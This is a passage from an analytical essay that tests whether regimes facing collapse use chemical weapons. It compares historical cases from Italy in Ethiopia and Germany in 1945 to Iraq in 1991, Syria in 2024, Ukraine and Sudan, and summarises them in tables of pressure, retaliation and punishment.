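Pressure was high in five of these seven cases, but the regime is known to have used a lethal agent in only one of the five. The prediction therefore fails in its simple form. A more careful version could still be right if the other regimes feared retaliation or had no working weapons, but not if they held back because they thought using gas was wrong.

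### Britain and Germany in the Second World War

In June 1940 most of the British army had just come home from Dunkirk without its heavy weapons, France was surrendering and the United States was not in the war. On 15 June General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas against German troops on the invasion beaches, even if Germany had not used it first. That would have broken the Geneva Protocol, because Germany was a party and Britain had reserved the right to use gas against a party only if it broke the Protocol first. One of Dill's staff objected that Britain would lose its moral advantage, and Dill dropped the idea. Winston Churchill revived it two weeks later, and the air force prepared to use Britain's few hundred tonnes of mustard gas.

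The Germans never landed, so Britain did not have to decide whether to use gas. Historians can be fairly sure of this account because the memos survive, and it supports the survival explanation as far as intentions go. A government that had promised not to use gas first was preparing to do so within weeks of a disaster. But Churchill asked about gas again in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, even though Britain was winning the war. His military planners advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate in kind.

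Germany itself showed all four signs of existential pressure by early 1945. It had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, which its enemies did not possess and had not discovered. It did not use tabun in battle. (Soviet accounts describe German troops forcing toxic smoke into quarries near Kerch, in Crimea, in 1942, but historians disagree about what the smoke was.)

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why Germany did not use chemical weapons in combat, and it fits 1943 and 1944 well. German leaders did not know that they alone had nerve agents. By post-war accounts, the industrial chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too. Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly promised to respond to gas attacks with gas. By 1944 Allied bombers could reach any German city, while the German air force could do little in return.

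Fear of retaliation explains Germany's restraint less well in the last weeks of the war. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry and bridges, so he was hardly holding back gas to spare German civilians. By the earlier reasoning, a leader with almost no chance of survival should accept nearly any risk for even a small gain. The armaments minister Albert Speer, while on trial for his life, said that some Nazi leaders, including Joseph Goebbels, had favoured using gas. But by then Germany had little fuel and few aircraft, and its troops were retreating through German towns, so gas may have offered no gain. Officers who expected to outlive the war also had a reason to avoid ordering its use.

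There is little direct evidence that Hitler had a personal horror of gas, which popular accounts often attribute to a gas attack that temporarily blinded him in 1918. He let the production of tabun continue for years, and his regime murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with gas. He may have disliked gas as a weapon of war, but he plainly did not object to poisoning people.

### Iran's objections and its late attempts

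Iran had a stronger case for using chemical weapons than any other government in this group. Iraq had been gassing Iranian soldiers since 1983, and Zanders reads the Geneva Protocol as allowing Iran to retaliate in kind. Iranian officials said that Islam and morality forbade it. Mohsen Rafighdoost, the wartime minister for the Revolutionary Guards, said decades later that Khomeini had twice refused, on religious grounds, to allow chemical weapons.

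For most of its war with Iraq, Iran had little ability to use chemical weapons. The Wilson Center cites an Iraqi intelligence assessment from December 1986 that Iran had no effective chemical weapons of its own making and could produce only small amounts of mustard gas. Its restraint before 1987 is therefore weak evidence that either religion or law held it back.

Iraqi records suggest that Iran's restraint ended once it had chemical weapons to use. Between 9 April 1987 and 28 May 1988, Iraqi intelligence recorded six Iranian attacks with mustard, one with phosgene (a choking agent), one with an unidentified gas and several with tear gas. Iraqi troops also captured 141 mortar shells that they said contained mustard. These were probably the shells that the UN team found unconvincing in 1987. An Iraqi laboratory reported that the mustard in one captured shell differed from Iraq's, which would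 rule out the possibility that Iran was simply firing captured Iraqi ammunition.

Specialists disagree about the value of these files as evidence. Michael Eisenstadt thinks they deserve more attention because they were secret and meant to warn Iraqi troops, not to persuade foreigners. Zanders replies that even if the reports are true, "a few munitions do not make a warfare capacity". Iraq accidentally gassed its own men many times, so an officer might easily have blamed the enemy for an Iraqi mistake. Iraq's leaders also wanted evidence against Iran. In a recorded meeting in July 1987 about the Security Council's ceasefire resolution, Saddam's deputy proposed telling the Iranians "you also attacked us" and bringing witnesses.

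The files are more believable because they don't claim that Iran used gas first or that it gassed Halabja, even though the Halabja accusation would have been the most useful one. The nearest incident they record is twenty mustard shells fired at an Iraqi division on 30 March 1988, two weeks after Halabja. Iran probably used mustard a few times in 1987 and 1988, on a far smaller scale than Iraq, but no independent investigator has confirmed this.

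The American suggestion that Iran shared the blame for Halabja is much weaker. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* collects witness evidence against it. Families from the area told American doctors that they were at home when aircraft dropped the gas. A medical team that reached the town the following week thought the victims had been caught by surprise while driving, eating or fetching water. Witnesses did see Iranian soldiers there in gas masks and protective clothing, but this was an ordinary precaution after years of Iraqi attacks.

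By the summer of 1988 Iran was losing ground, running out of volunteers and without a powerful ally. Iraqi missiles had hit Tehran, but no army threatened it, so the pressure on the regime was medium. Iraqi intelligence warned that Iran was likely to use chemical weapons against Iraqi cities, "especially Baghdad", but Iran never did. The Wilson Center suggests that Iran's leaders feared a larger Iraqi escalation and saw more value in trading their chemical shells to Libya for mines or missiles. Religious objections may have delayed the Iranian programme, and perhaps kept it small, but they did not prevent it.

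### Iraq against the coalition

Saddam had to decide twice in early 1991 whether to use chemical weapons, each time against a different enemy. He had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States began bombing Iraq on 17 January and launched a ground attack on 24 February. In four days Iraq lost Kuwait, tens of thousands of its soldiers surrendered, and coalition troops cut the main road between Baghdad and Basra. No foreign government was coming to Iraq's aid. The pressure on the regime in those last days counts as high, although the coalition had said it wanted only to free Kuwait.

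Allied officers had expected Iraq to use gas. The Los Angeles Times' *No Poison Gas--a Mystery for the Allies* (1991) called Iraq's failure to do so one of the war's great puzzles. "I don't know the answer but thank God they didn't," General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, said on 27 February.

By 1991 Iraq had thousands of chemical rockets, shells and bombs, and 50 nerve agent warheads for its long-range missiles, according to the Special Advisor to the DCI. An Iraqi recording, probably from the second week of January, shows that Saddam was thinking about using them. In the excerpts in *Regime Strategic Intent*, he told senior officials to give chemical and biological weapons to the units that would fire them. Everyone had to be ready from 15 January, the UN's deadline for leaving Kuwait. He named Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets. He told the officials that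 somebody else would give them the order if they no longer heard his voice.

Iraq later told UN inspectors that these weapons were only for use after a nuclear attack on Baghdad, and that field commanders had authority to retaliate. The claim suited a government under inspection, and Saddam sets no such condition in the recorded excerpts. But it fits what he had said earlier. A month before the invasion of Kuwait, he told advisers that the Americans, the British or the Israelis would use atomic weapons against him "if the going gets hard", according to The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* (2017). He added that he could respond only with chemical and biological weapons.

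### Three disputed explanations

The best-known explanation for Iraq's restraint is an American nuclear threat. In January 1991 Secretary of State James Baker brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush to a meeting with Tariq Aziz in Geneva. In the letter, as quoted in The Peninsula, Bush warned that the United States would "not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons" or the destruction of Kuwait's oilfields. The letter did not mention nuclear weapons, but officials did not rule them out. Bush had privately decided against a nuclear response even if Iraq used gas, the Acronym Institute reports. Baker later called this approach "calculated ambiguity".

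David Palkki, who worked on the captured Iraqi archive, doubts that the threat stopped Saddam from using gas. In the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), he points out that Saddam thought a nuclear attack possible whether or not Iraq used gas. The regime had dispersed the Republican Guard and rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. Golov goes further in *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (2013), concluding from the same archive that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in protecting Israel.

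Palkki's point is weaker than it looks, because Saddam could have considered a nuclear strike possible in any case and still have thought that gassing Tel Aviv would make one far more likely. His conduct towards Israel suggests something like this. He fired conventional missiles at Israeli cities, hoping to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition. Chemical warheads would have been more likely to provoke Israel, so he apparently wanted only a limited Israeli response. An analysis by the Federation of American Scientists likewise attributes his restraint with missiles to the threat of retaliation.

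The burning of Kuwait's oilfields is a better objection to the claim that Bush's letter deterred Saddam from using chemical weapons. The letter warned against both acts in the same sentence, yet Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells. The written threat was therefore not enough on its own. Saddam may have held back his chemical weapons because he expected Americans to avenge gassed soldiers or cities much more fiercely than burning oil, whatever the letter said.

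A second explanation is that Saddam feared the coalition would march on Baghdad if he used gas. Palkki discounts this too, because Saddam believed that Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. But Washington could want him gone without being ready to invade, and chemical attacks would have made an invasion easier to justify to Americans. On the eve of the ground war, Saddam announced that Iraq would match whatever weapons its enemies used and would "under no circumstances" give up Iraq, which he described as running from Zakho in the north to the sea. An opinion article carried by MTV Lebanon (2013) argues that he was holding the weapons back as a last resort to protect Baghdad. If so, he was relying on the threat of chemical weapons to survive, as Assad did in July 2012. Using them too early would have removed that threat and invited the invasion it was supposed to prevent.

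The third explanation is that Iraq could not have used the weapons effectively. Palkki rejects this as a full explanation, since Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of military industry, told Saddam in January that everything was ready, and Iraqi missiles reached Israel and Saudi Arabia. People rarely brought Saddam bad news, so Kamil's assurance is weaker evidence than the missile launches. The explanation is stronger for the battlefield. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gulf War Non-Use of Chemical Weapons* reports that coalition troops found no chemical rounds among captured munitions in the Kuwaiti theatre. Senior Iraqi prisoners agreed that their divisions had received none. Press reports during the war, based on intercepted messages, had claimed that front-line commanders had permission to fire chemical weapons once the ground attack began. Even if they did, units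 without chemical weapons could not have acted on it.

Perhaps the most neglected explanation is that Saddam did not need to risk using chemical weapons. He could keep power by giving up Kuwait, and the ground war ended after about a hundred hours. A leader who can survive by giving up occupied territory has much less reason to take a desperate risk. The four signs of existential pressure cover losses and broken units, but not whether a ruler can end the danger by retreating.

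### Sarin against the uprising

That way out did not help Saddam against his own people. Days after the ceasefire of 28 February, Shi'ites in southern Iraq rose against him, and Kurds in the north soon followed. *Regime Strategic Intent* describes all but two of Iraq's 18 provinces as in open revolt, although other histories usually count 14. Rebels took the holy city of Karbala, about 100 kilometres from Baghdad. Saddam's army was shattered, he had no foreign allies, and he was closer to losing power than at any time in the war with Iran. A former senior member of the chemical weapons programme recalled that the regime was "shaking" and wanted something quick.

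Early on 7 March an Iraqi the investigators could not identify asked for permission to use "liquids" against rebels around Najaf, another holy city. Husayn Kamil ordered officials to prepare chemical weapons. He first wanted VX, a nerve agent, but none was available. He then asked for mustard, but the regime ruled it out because the coalition might find its lasting traces, and settled on sarin. Helicopters flew dozens of sorties against rebels in the Karbala area, dropping between 10 and 20 sarin bombs by one participant's estimate and as many as 32 by another account.

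Kamil's office telephoned the officer in charge, angry that the bomb attacks had failed. Over the next two weeks, helicopters instead dropped more than 200 large tear gas bombs around Karbala and Najaf. Trailers brought mustard gas bombs to the airbase, but nobody unloaded them.

The evidence for this comes mainly from members of the chemical programme whom the Iraq Survey Group interviewed after 2003. They are more credible than prisoners who denied everything, because they admitted to something that outsiders had not proved. The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991* calls the finding the first outside confirmation, and UN inspectors acknowledged that they had missed the episode. Nobody knows how many people the sarin killed. The Survey Group is inconsistent about whether it worked. In one volume of its report, the group claims that Iraq used chemical weapons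 "successfully" to help crush the revolt, while in another it describes the failed bombs and the angry telephone call. The second account is more detailed and more likely to be correct.

An earlier inquiry by the US Department of Defense, *Possible Post War Use of Chemical War Agents Against Civilians by Iraq* (2000), found nothing definite. It drew on interviews with more than 100 front-line medical staff, none of whom reported treating a suspected chemical casualty from the revolt. Some soldiers had seen refugees with blisters, which napalm or acid could also have caused, and helicopters spraying something over Nasiriyah. But the inquiry concentrated on blister agents, and Nasiriyah was the only rebel city that American troops could observe. If the Survey Group is right, the regime used a nerve agent around Karbala and Najaf.

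The inquiry preserved some evidence from the time. An American intelligence report of 8 March 1991 stated that Iraq was considering dropping "special ordnance" on the city of Hilla, and that a senior leader, possibly Saddam, might have approved it. Another report described a plan to use unspecified "liquids" at Najaf. Both reports date from the days of the events that the Iraqi officials described more than a decade later, so the confession does not rest on memory alone.

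### Why the rebels got gas and the coalition did not

The most obvious difference between the two decisions is that the coalition, unlike the rebels, could retaliate. The regime was still worried about the coalition in March, or it would have had no reason to reject mustard. It risked using a chemical weapon while foreign troops were on Iraqi soil, but chose the agent they were less likely to detect. Ewen Buchanan, a spokesman for the UN inspectors, told the Arms Control Association that the regime probably wanted the psychological effect of a chemical weapon and used what was available.

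Besides retaliation, two other things had changed by March. Saddam was in greater danger, and he could no longer escape it by retreating from Kuwait. Chemical weapons were also more useful against rebels without masks than against coalition troops who had trained and dressed for a chemical war. In the earlier arithmetic, *s* and *r* had fallen and *g* had risen, and all three changes favoured using the weapons.

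Across these episodes, Iraq's decisions about chemical weapons followed the risk of punishment more closely than the danger to the regime. The regime gassed Kurdish villages in August 1988, when it was under little pressure and had little to fear from abroad, but held back in February 1991, when it was under high pressure and had a great deal to fear. Three decisions by one ruler cannot settle the question, but they fit the idea that a credible threat can restrain even a frightened leader if he still has something to lose. They also suggest that such a threat may protect only some potential victims. Fear of American retaliation probably helped protect American soldiers and allied cities, but it did much less for Iraqis in Karbala.

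Saddam used no chemical weapons when American and British forces invaded in 2003, although he faced certain removal. This is not evidence of restraint, because the Special Advisor judges that Iraq had destroyed its hidden stock in 1991 and made no more. Saddam's son Uday, who commanded a militia, reportedly tried to get chemical weapons for the war, but there is no evidence that he found any.

### Libya in 2011

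Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. It had destroyed roughly half by February 2011, when the uprising against him began. NATO aircraft bombed his forces from March. Rebels took Tripoli in August and killed him in October. His government showed every sign of existential pressure for months, but no investigator has confirmed a chemical attack.

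Disarmament is probably a large part of why Gaddafi held back. He had given up his declared chemical bombs years before, and most of the remaining mustard was in storage containers at a remote desert depot. He still had some chemical weapons, because the new authorities later found undeclared mustard shells, which the Wilson Center thinks may have come from Iran. Fear of a harsher NATO response may also have mattered. No known document or witness settles what he intended. But partial disarmament at least left him fewer options than he would have had in 2003, which gives some support to the argument for removing such weapons in peacetime.

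### Assad's last twelve days

Rebels attacked from Idlib on 27 November 2024. They took Aleppo within days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, by which time Assad had fled to Russia. The army was disintegrating, and neither Russia nor Iran sent enough help to save it. The pressure on the regime was as high as the definition allows. The OPCW has attributed no attack later than 2018 to Assad's forces, but it has examined only a few incidents in any period, so the lack of a later finding does not prove that they stopped using chemical weapons.

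The speed of the collapse only partly explains why Assad did not use chemical weapons. His government lost Aleppo in three days, which left little time to plan. But the American account of Ghouta implies that three days of preparation were enough in 2013, and Assad had more than a week after Aleppo fell. A chlorine attack should have been even quicker to arrange, since his field commanders had once had standing permission to use it.

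The hidden munitions may have been unusable. The bombs that Syria declared and began destroying in 2026 were empty, and sarin tends to degrade in storage. This would explain why Assad did not use sarin better than why he did not use chlorine, which was easy to obtain. He also had reason to fear foreign air strikes, because the United States and its allies had bombed Syria twice over its use of gas. If that fear had been the main restraint, it should have weakened as the rebels approached Damascus, because an air strike is a modest penalty for a ruler who expects to lose everything within the week.

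Disobedience is harder to assess. Soldiers across the country were abandoning their posts, and an officer who expected the rebels to win would not have wanted to be held responsible for a chemical attack. But nobody has produced an order that officers refused. Assad quite possibly never gave one, or gave no useful orders of any kind in the final days.

The availability of exile may matter more than any of these. In the earlier calculation, a leader who lost power lost everything, but Assad had somewhere to go. Suppose a leader values a safe exile half as much as staying in power, and would forfeit it if foreign governments punished him for using gas. If gas would raise his chance of survival from 5% to 10%, he should accept at most about a 4.5% risk of punishment, compared with 50% if he had no exile to lose. The numbers are invented, but the effect is large for any leader who values exile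 highly.

The offer of a safe exit would then have given a losing ruler a reason to stop, which the Convention and two rounds of air strikes had not reliably done. This is a guess, since there is no record of what Assad thought in those days or what Moscow promised him. The drawback of such an offer is that a ruler whom a foreign ally will shelter has less reason to fear prosecution for what he did before he left.

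## Chemical attacks by other governments, from Ethiopia to Sudan

Iraq and Syria both gassed people when their rulers were in little danger, but both regimes had been in serious danger at some point. They may have started using gas out of fear and continued after the danger passed. Governments that were never close to falling are therefore a better test of whether regimes use chemical weapons only when their survival is threatened. Italy in the 1930s and Egypt in the 1960s show that they do not, since both used poison gas in poorer countries while their own regimes were safe. The other three cases are less clear, because the evidence is thinner or the chemical was milder.

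| Case | Pressure on the attacker's regime | Could the victims answer in kind? | Evidence of chemical attacks | Desperation argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–1936 | Low | No | Conclusive | Against |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–1967 | Low until June 1967 | No | Strong for 1967, weaker before | Against |
| Libya in Chad, 1987 | Medium | No | Weak | Weakly for, if it happened |
| Russia in Ukraine, 2024 | Low | With tear gas, probably | Strong for tear gas, disputed for anything stronger | Against |
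| Sudan, 2024 | Medium | Not as far as anyone knows | Credible but unconfirmed | For, if it happened |

### Italy in Ethiopia

Italian troops invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 because Benito Mussolini wanted an African empire. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Mussolini's regime showed none of the four signs of existential pressure. Italy had nearly 600 aircraft in the war, while Ethiopia had 13.

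Italy turned to gas after a setback. In mid-December Ethiopian armies counter-attacked in the north and drove back some Italian units. About a week later Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas around the river crossings the Ethiopians were using. In October Mussolini had cabled General Rodolfo Graziani, allowing him to use gas as an "ultima ratio", a last resort, to overcome resistance or meet a counter-attack. That condition concerned military trouble in Africa, not a threat to the government in Rome. On 28 December Mussolini authorised gas on a large scale, and Italy kept using it once it was winning. At the second battle of Tembien, in late February 1936, Italy used mustard gas heavily even though it had 70,000 men, and another 50,000 in reserve, against 40,000 Ethiopians. It suffered about 600 casualties to Ethiopia's 8,000.

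Mussolini was nowhere near losing the war in December 1935. Defeat would arguably have threatened his regime, since the Italian government had fallen after Ethiopia beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. But if the risk of humiliation abroad counts as existential pressure, almost every colonial war involved it.

Ethiopia had very few gas masks and no chemical weapons with which to retaliate. Italy justified its attacks partly by claiming that Ethiopians had tortured and killed a captured pilot, Tito Minniti. It is unknown whether he died in captivity or in combat. But the mustard attacks had begun before he died on 26 December, and the killing of a prisoner would not have released Italy from the Protocol.

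The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they did not cover oil. It added no penalty for the use of gas and lifted the sanctions in July 1936, two months after Italy won. Red Cross doctors had treated mustard gas burns, but the ICRC cited its neutrality and declined to give the League its evidence. Historians no longer dispute that the gas attacks happened, because Mussolini's telegrams survive and the Italian defence ministry acknowledged the attacks in 1996.

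### Egypt in Yemen

Egypt sent troops to North Yemen in 1962 to defend a new republic against supporters of the deposed king. The royalists, like Kurdish guerrillas later in Iraq, fought from mountain villages and caves that soldiers struggled to reach. Egypt seems to have used gas to attack these places without risking heavy losses in another ground operation, and to frighten the villagers who sheltered the royalists. The royalists could not respond with gas.

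The attacks were small at first. One on the village of Kawma in June 1963 killed seven people, though UN observers could not confirm it. An attack on Kitaf in January 1967 killed about 140. That May, ICRC doctors reached the village of Gahar soon after an attack, examined survivors and exhumed bodies, and concluded that toxic gas had killed the victims. Egypt denied using gas. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had little to fear from the UN, where Secretary-General U Thant said he was powerless to act. The ICRC publicly expressed alarm, but nobody imposed sanctions. The law also favored Egypt to some extent, because Yemen had not joined the Geneva Protocol and the war was partly a civil war.

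Losing in Yemen would have reduced Nasser's prestige and influence, but the royalist tribesmen would not have invaded Egypt. The pressure on his regime was low until June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of his air force, routed his army in Sinai and reached the Suez Canal. For a few days the pressure was high or close to it, and Nasser offered to resign. Yet there is no confirmed Egyptian chemical attack on Israel, whose aircraft could by then have struck Egyptian cities almost at will. Egypt held back against Israel when its regime was in danger, although it had gassed Yemeni villagers while the regime was safe. Saddam later made the same distinction, gassing Kurds but not the coalition. The comparison is imperfect because the Sinai army collapsed so fast that it may have had no chance to use gas. Egypt agreed in August to leave Yemen, and its chemical attacks there ended at about that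 time.

### Libya in Chad

Muammar Gaddafi's army had occupied northern Chad for years when Chadian forces began to drive it out in January 1987. By early September the Chadians had destroyed several Libyan garrisons and raided an airbase inside Libya. American officials accused Libya of attacking Chadian troops with mustard gas that year, probably using munitions from Iran, and said that the wind blew some of the gas back onto Libyan soldiers. Chad had no chemical weapons, and the United States sent it gas masks. No independent investigator confirmed the attack, so the case rests largely on American claims.

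Libya was losing ground in Chad and its expeditionary force was breaking, both signs of existential pressure. But Tripoli was more than 1,000 kilometres from the fighting, so the pressure was medium at most. Gaddafi could also end the danger by giving up Chadian territory, as Saddam later gave up Kuwait, and he accepted a ceasefire that September.

If the attack happened, it supports a weaker claim than the survival explanation, namely that governments use gas when a particular operation is failing. That claim also fits Italy in December 1935 and the Syrian government's stalled offensive before Ghouta. Operations fail much more often than regimes do, so if the claim is right, chemical attacks would be a risk even in many wars that rulers do not expect to lose.

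### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia is the best-armed government accused of chemical attacks in recent years. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of breaking this ban. In May 2024 the OPCW found the accusations "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*.

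Ukraine reported that a drone had dropped a grenade into a trench near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. A soldier who went to look had streaming eyes for about five minutes and a blocked nose for about twenty. The OPCW sent samples to two laboratories, which separately found CS, a common tear gas, in the grenade and in the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). In February 2025 the OPCW reported that it had also found CS in all four grenades that Ukraine had collected from three incidents in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Ukrainian investigators had taken the samples, but the OPCW checked their records and video and was satisfied that nobody had tampered with the samples. The OPCW also sent a team in response to another incident on 28 February 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

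These findings identify the chemical but not who used it. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* overstates the first report, which names no user. The Moscow Times (2025) more accurately reports that the OPCW blamed neither side. Russia is still the obvious suspect, because the grenades were in Ukrainian trenches facing Russian lines.

In November 2026, a Ukrainian investigation with OPCW help concluded that a Russian drone had dropped the canister in one incident of September 2024, apparently the one near Illinka (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the CS, but the attribution to Russia is Ukraine's own. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to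 stop and asked for the OPCW's own procedures to be used to identify those responsible (The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia*).

The claims about stronger chemicals come from governments. In 2024 the United States and then Britain accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, and imposed sanctions. None of the OPCW findings described here includes chloropicrin, but this does not refute the claim, because the laboratories could test only the samples Ukraine gave them, which came from a few incidents.

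Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 attacks with tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical attention in about 3,000 of them. Its army often cannot identify the chemical. A Ukrainian colonel told The Kyiv Independent that it was identified in only 15 of 323 cases in one month of 2024. The totals may therefore be a fair measure of how often soldiers report gas, but they are weak evidence of how much of it was worse than tear gas.

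Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. In July 2026 its representative to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that Ukraine had failed to meet its obligations under the Convention, and Russia alleged that Ukraine had attacked with chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April that year, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. The RIA Novosti report cites no independent laboratory finding.

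If Ukraine is right about who dropped the grenades, the case counts against the desperation argument. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region in September 2024, but that is at most one sign of existential pressure. Moscow was not under threat, and the Russian army was advancing in eastern Ukraine. The gas was useful because it drove soldiers out of trenches into the open, where drones and artillery could kill them. Ukraine could probably retaliate with tear gas of its own, but that would do little to deter an army with more drones and shells to follow it up. However, tear gas is far less lethal than sarin, and a government willing to use it may not be willing to use anything deadlier.

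### The allegations against Sudan's army

Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The United States sanctioned Burhan in January 2025, partly over alleged chemical weapons use. On 24 April, a senior State Department official formally determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons, in a notice that follows the wording of a 1991 law (US State Department, 2025). The first sanctions under that law took effect in June. American officials dated the attacks to 2024 but published no evidence. They first publicly named the chemical, chlorine, in July 2026, according to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24.

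Journalists have published more than the American government has. In October 2025 the broadcaster France 24 reported on two incidents north of Khartoum in September 2024, around an oil refinery at Jaili and the nearby Garri military base, both then held by the RSF. France 24's journalists located photographs and videos of chlorine containers beside small craters, and of a yellow-green cloud. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) independently confirms the locations of the videos. Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* adds that only the army could carry out such attacks from the air. The same kind of argument pointed to Syrian government helicopters.

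In September 2026 The New York Times and The Washington Post described a leaked dossier of nearly 150 documents, images, videos and voice notes, plus several thousand text messages, much of it apparently from the phones of senior officers. The material depicts a secret unit that made chlorine weapons over six months in 2024, and a later attempt to hide the work. Some messages suggest Burhan knew about it, according to Khaleej Times' *Secret dossier adds to evidence of chemical weapons in Sudan* (2026). The Post consulted more than two dozen specialists, who all found the material credible but said a firm conclusion would require access to the sites and witnesses (Infobae's *Documentos revelan un presunto arsenal de armas químicas en Sudán* (2026)).

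The dossier has two weaknesses. It came from a Middle Eastern intelligence agency that insisted on anonymity, and governments in the region have taken sides in the war. It is also not fully independent of the American finding, because American officials had used some of its images in their January 2025 assessment. France 24's evidence is more useful as a check because outsiders could verify where the videos were filmed.

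Former OPCW officials have also interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), their 32-page report found credible evidence that people were exposed to toxic chemicals in 2024 and 2025. The team did not conclude that the cause was a chemical weapon, though two members thought chlorine might explain a September 2024 incident.

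Sudan's government calls the accusations "baseless" and "political blackmail", according to Arab News' *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024*. A national committee set up by the government reported in September 2025 that it had found no chemical contamination in Khartoum state. In an interim report in July 2026, the committee again found no evidence in the places it had examined (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). These findings are a weak defence, because chlorine leaves little lasting trace and the committee answers to the accused government. Sudan also says that it invited American experts to investigate and that Washington never replied.

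The United States rejected the committee's work and demanded immediate international inspections, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). A second round of American sanctions, including a ban on flights by state-owned airlines, took effect on 20 July. Yet when the OPCW's members met in November, Dallafior complained that "no detailed information has been shared with the Secretariat" (allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026). The United States was apparently withholding its evidence from the organisation it wanted to inspect Sudan.

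At the same meeting, Sudan lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, as the United States had urged. Rwanda lost its seat too, so ordinary rotation may explain part of the change. Sudan's delegation reaffirmed its commitment to the Convention (allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026)). Several countries have asked the OPCW to obtain clarifications from Sudan, a milder step than the challenge inspection that Human Rights Watch wants. As of December 2026, no international inspector is known to have visited the alleged sites.

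The army was under medium pressure in September 2024, after coming close to high pressure earlier that year. The RSF held most of Khartoum and had taken more towns in the south-east that summer. But the army still had its wartime seat at Port Sudan, was receiving foreign weapons, and was about to begin an offensive in the capital. If the allegations are true, the army began making chlorine weapons while it was losing, which supports the desperation argument better than any other case in this group. The allegations would also be consistent with an army trying to break a stalemate. Reports of further incidents in 2025, when the army recaptured Khartoum, would suggest that it kept using gas while winning, but the evidence for them is even weaker.

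## Why the prohibition failed in some cases and held in others

Danger to the regime does not reliably distinguish the governments that used chemical weapons from those that held back. The table lists it with three other factors a ruler would weigh: the weapons available, the victims' ability to retaliate, and the punishment the ruler could expect. Punishment here means serious harm from any government, including the victims' own. The ratings are judgements based on earlier threats and responses, not on what the ruler then did.

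| Case | Pressure | Weapons in hand | Could the victims or their allies retaliate? | Expected punishment | Lethal chemical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–1936 | Low | Mustard | No | Low | Yes |
| Britain, summer 1940 | Medium | A little mustard | Yes | High | No |
| Germany, early 1945 | High | Thousands of tonnes | Yes | High | None confirmed |
| Egypt in Yemen, to May 1967 | Low | Enough for repeated attacks | No | Low | Yes |
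| Iraq against Iran, July 1982 | High | Mustard, perhaps not ready | No | Uncertain | None confirmed |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–1988 | Low to medium | A growing arsenal | Barely | Low | Yes |
| Iraq against Kurds, 1987–1988 | Medium, then low | A large arsenal | No | Very low | Yes |
| Iran against Iraq, 1987–1988 | Medium | A little mustard | Yes | High | Probably, on a small scale |
| Iraq against the coalition, February 1991 | High | A large arsenal | Yes | High | None confirmed |
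| Iraq against rebels, March 1991 | High | Whatever was within reach | No | Medium | Yes |
| Libya, 2011 | High | Some mustard, mostly not in munitions | Yes, through NATO | High | None confirmed |
| Syria, July 2012 | High | A large arsenal | No | Uncertain | None confirmed |
| Syria, December 2012 – August 2013 | High, then medium | A large arsenal | No | Uncertain, then lower | Yes |
| Syria, 2014–2018 | Low to high | Chlorine and hidden sarin | No | Low until the 2017 air strike | Yes |
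| Syria, late 2024 | High | Chlorine, and munitions of doubtful use | No | Medium | None confirmed |

The table leaves out Chad and Sudan, where no independent investigator has confirmed an attack, and Ukraine, where laboratories have confirmed only tear gas.

Seven of the regimes in the table were under high pressure throughout, and only one of them used a lethal agent. These cases were included because the desperation theory has trouble explaining them, so the low count does not show that danger makes rulers more careful. The table is also unrepresentative because Iraq and Syria supply nine of its fifteen rows and it leaves out the many governments that stored chemical weapons for decades without facing a crisis.

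These cases can refute claims that allow no exceptions. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia refutes the claim that regimes use gas only when they may fall, and Germany's decision not to use its nerve agents in battle refutes the claim that a falling regime uses every weapon it has. The cases can also show whether an explanation fits what rulers said and did at the time, but not how much any one condition raises the chance of an attack.

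### Desperation

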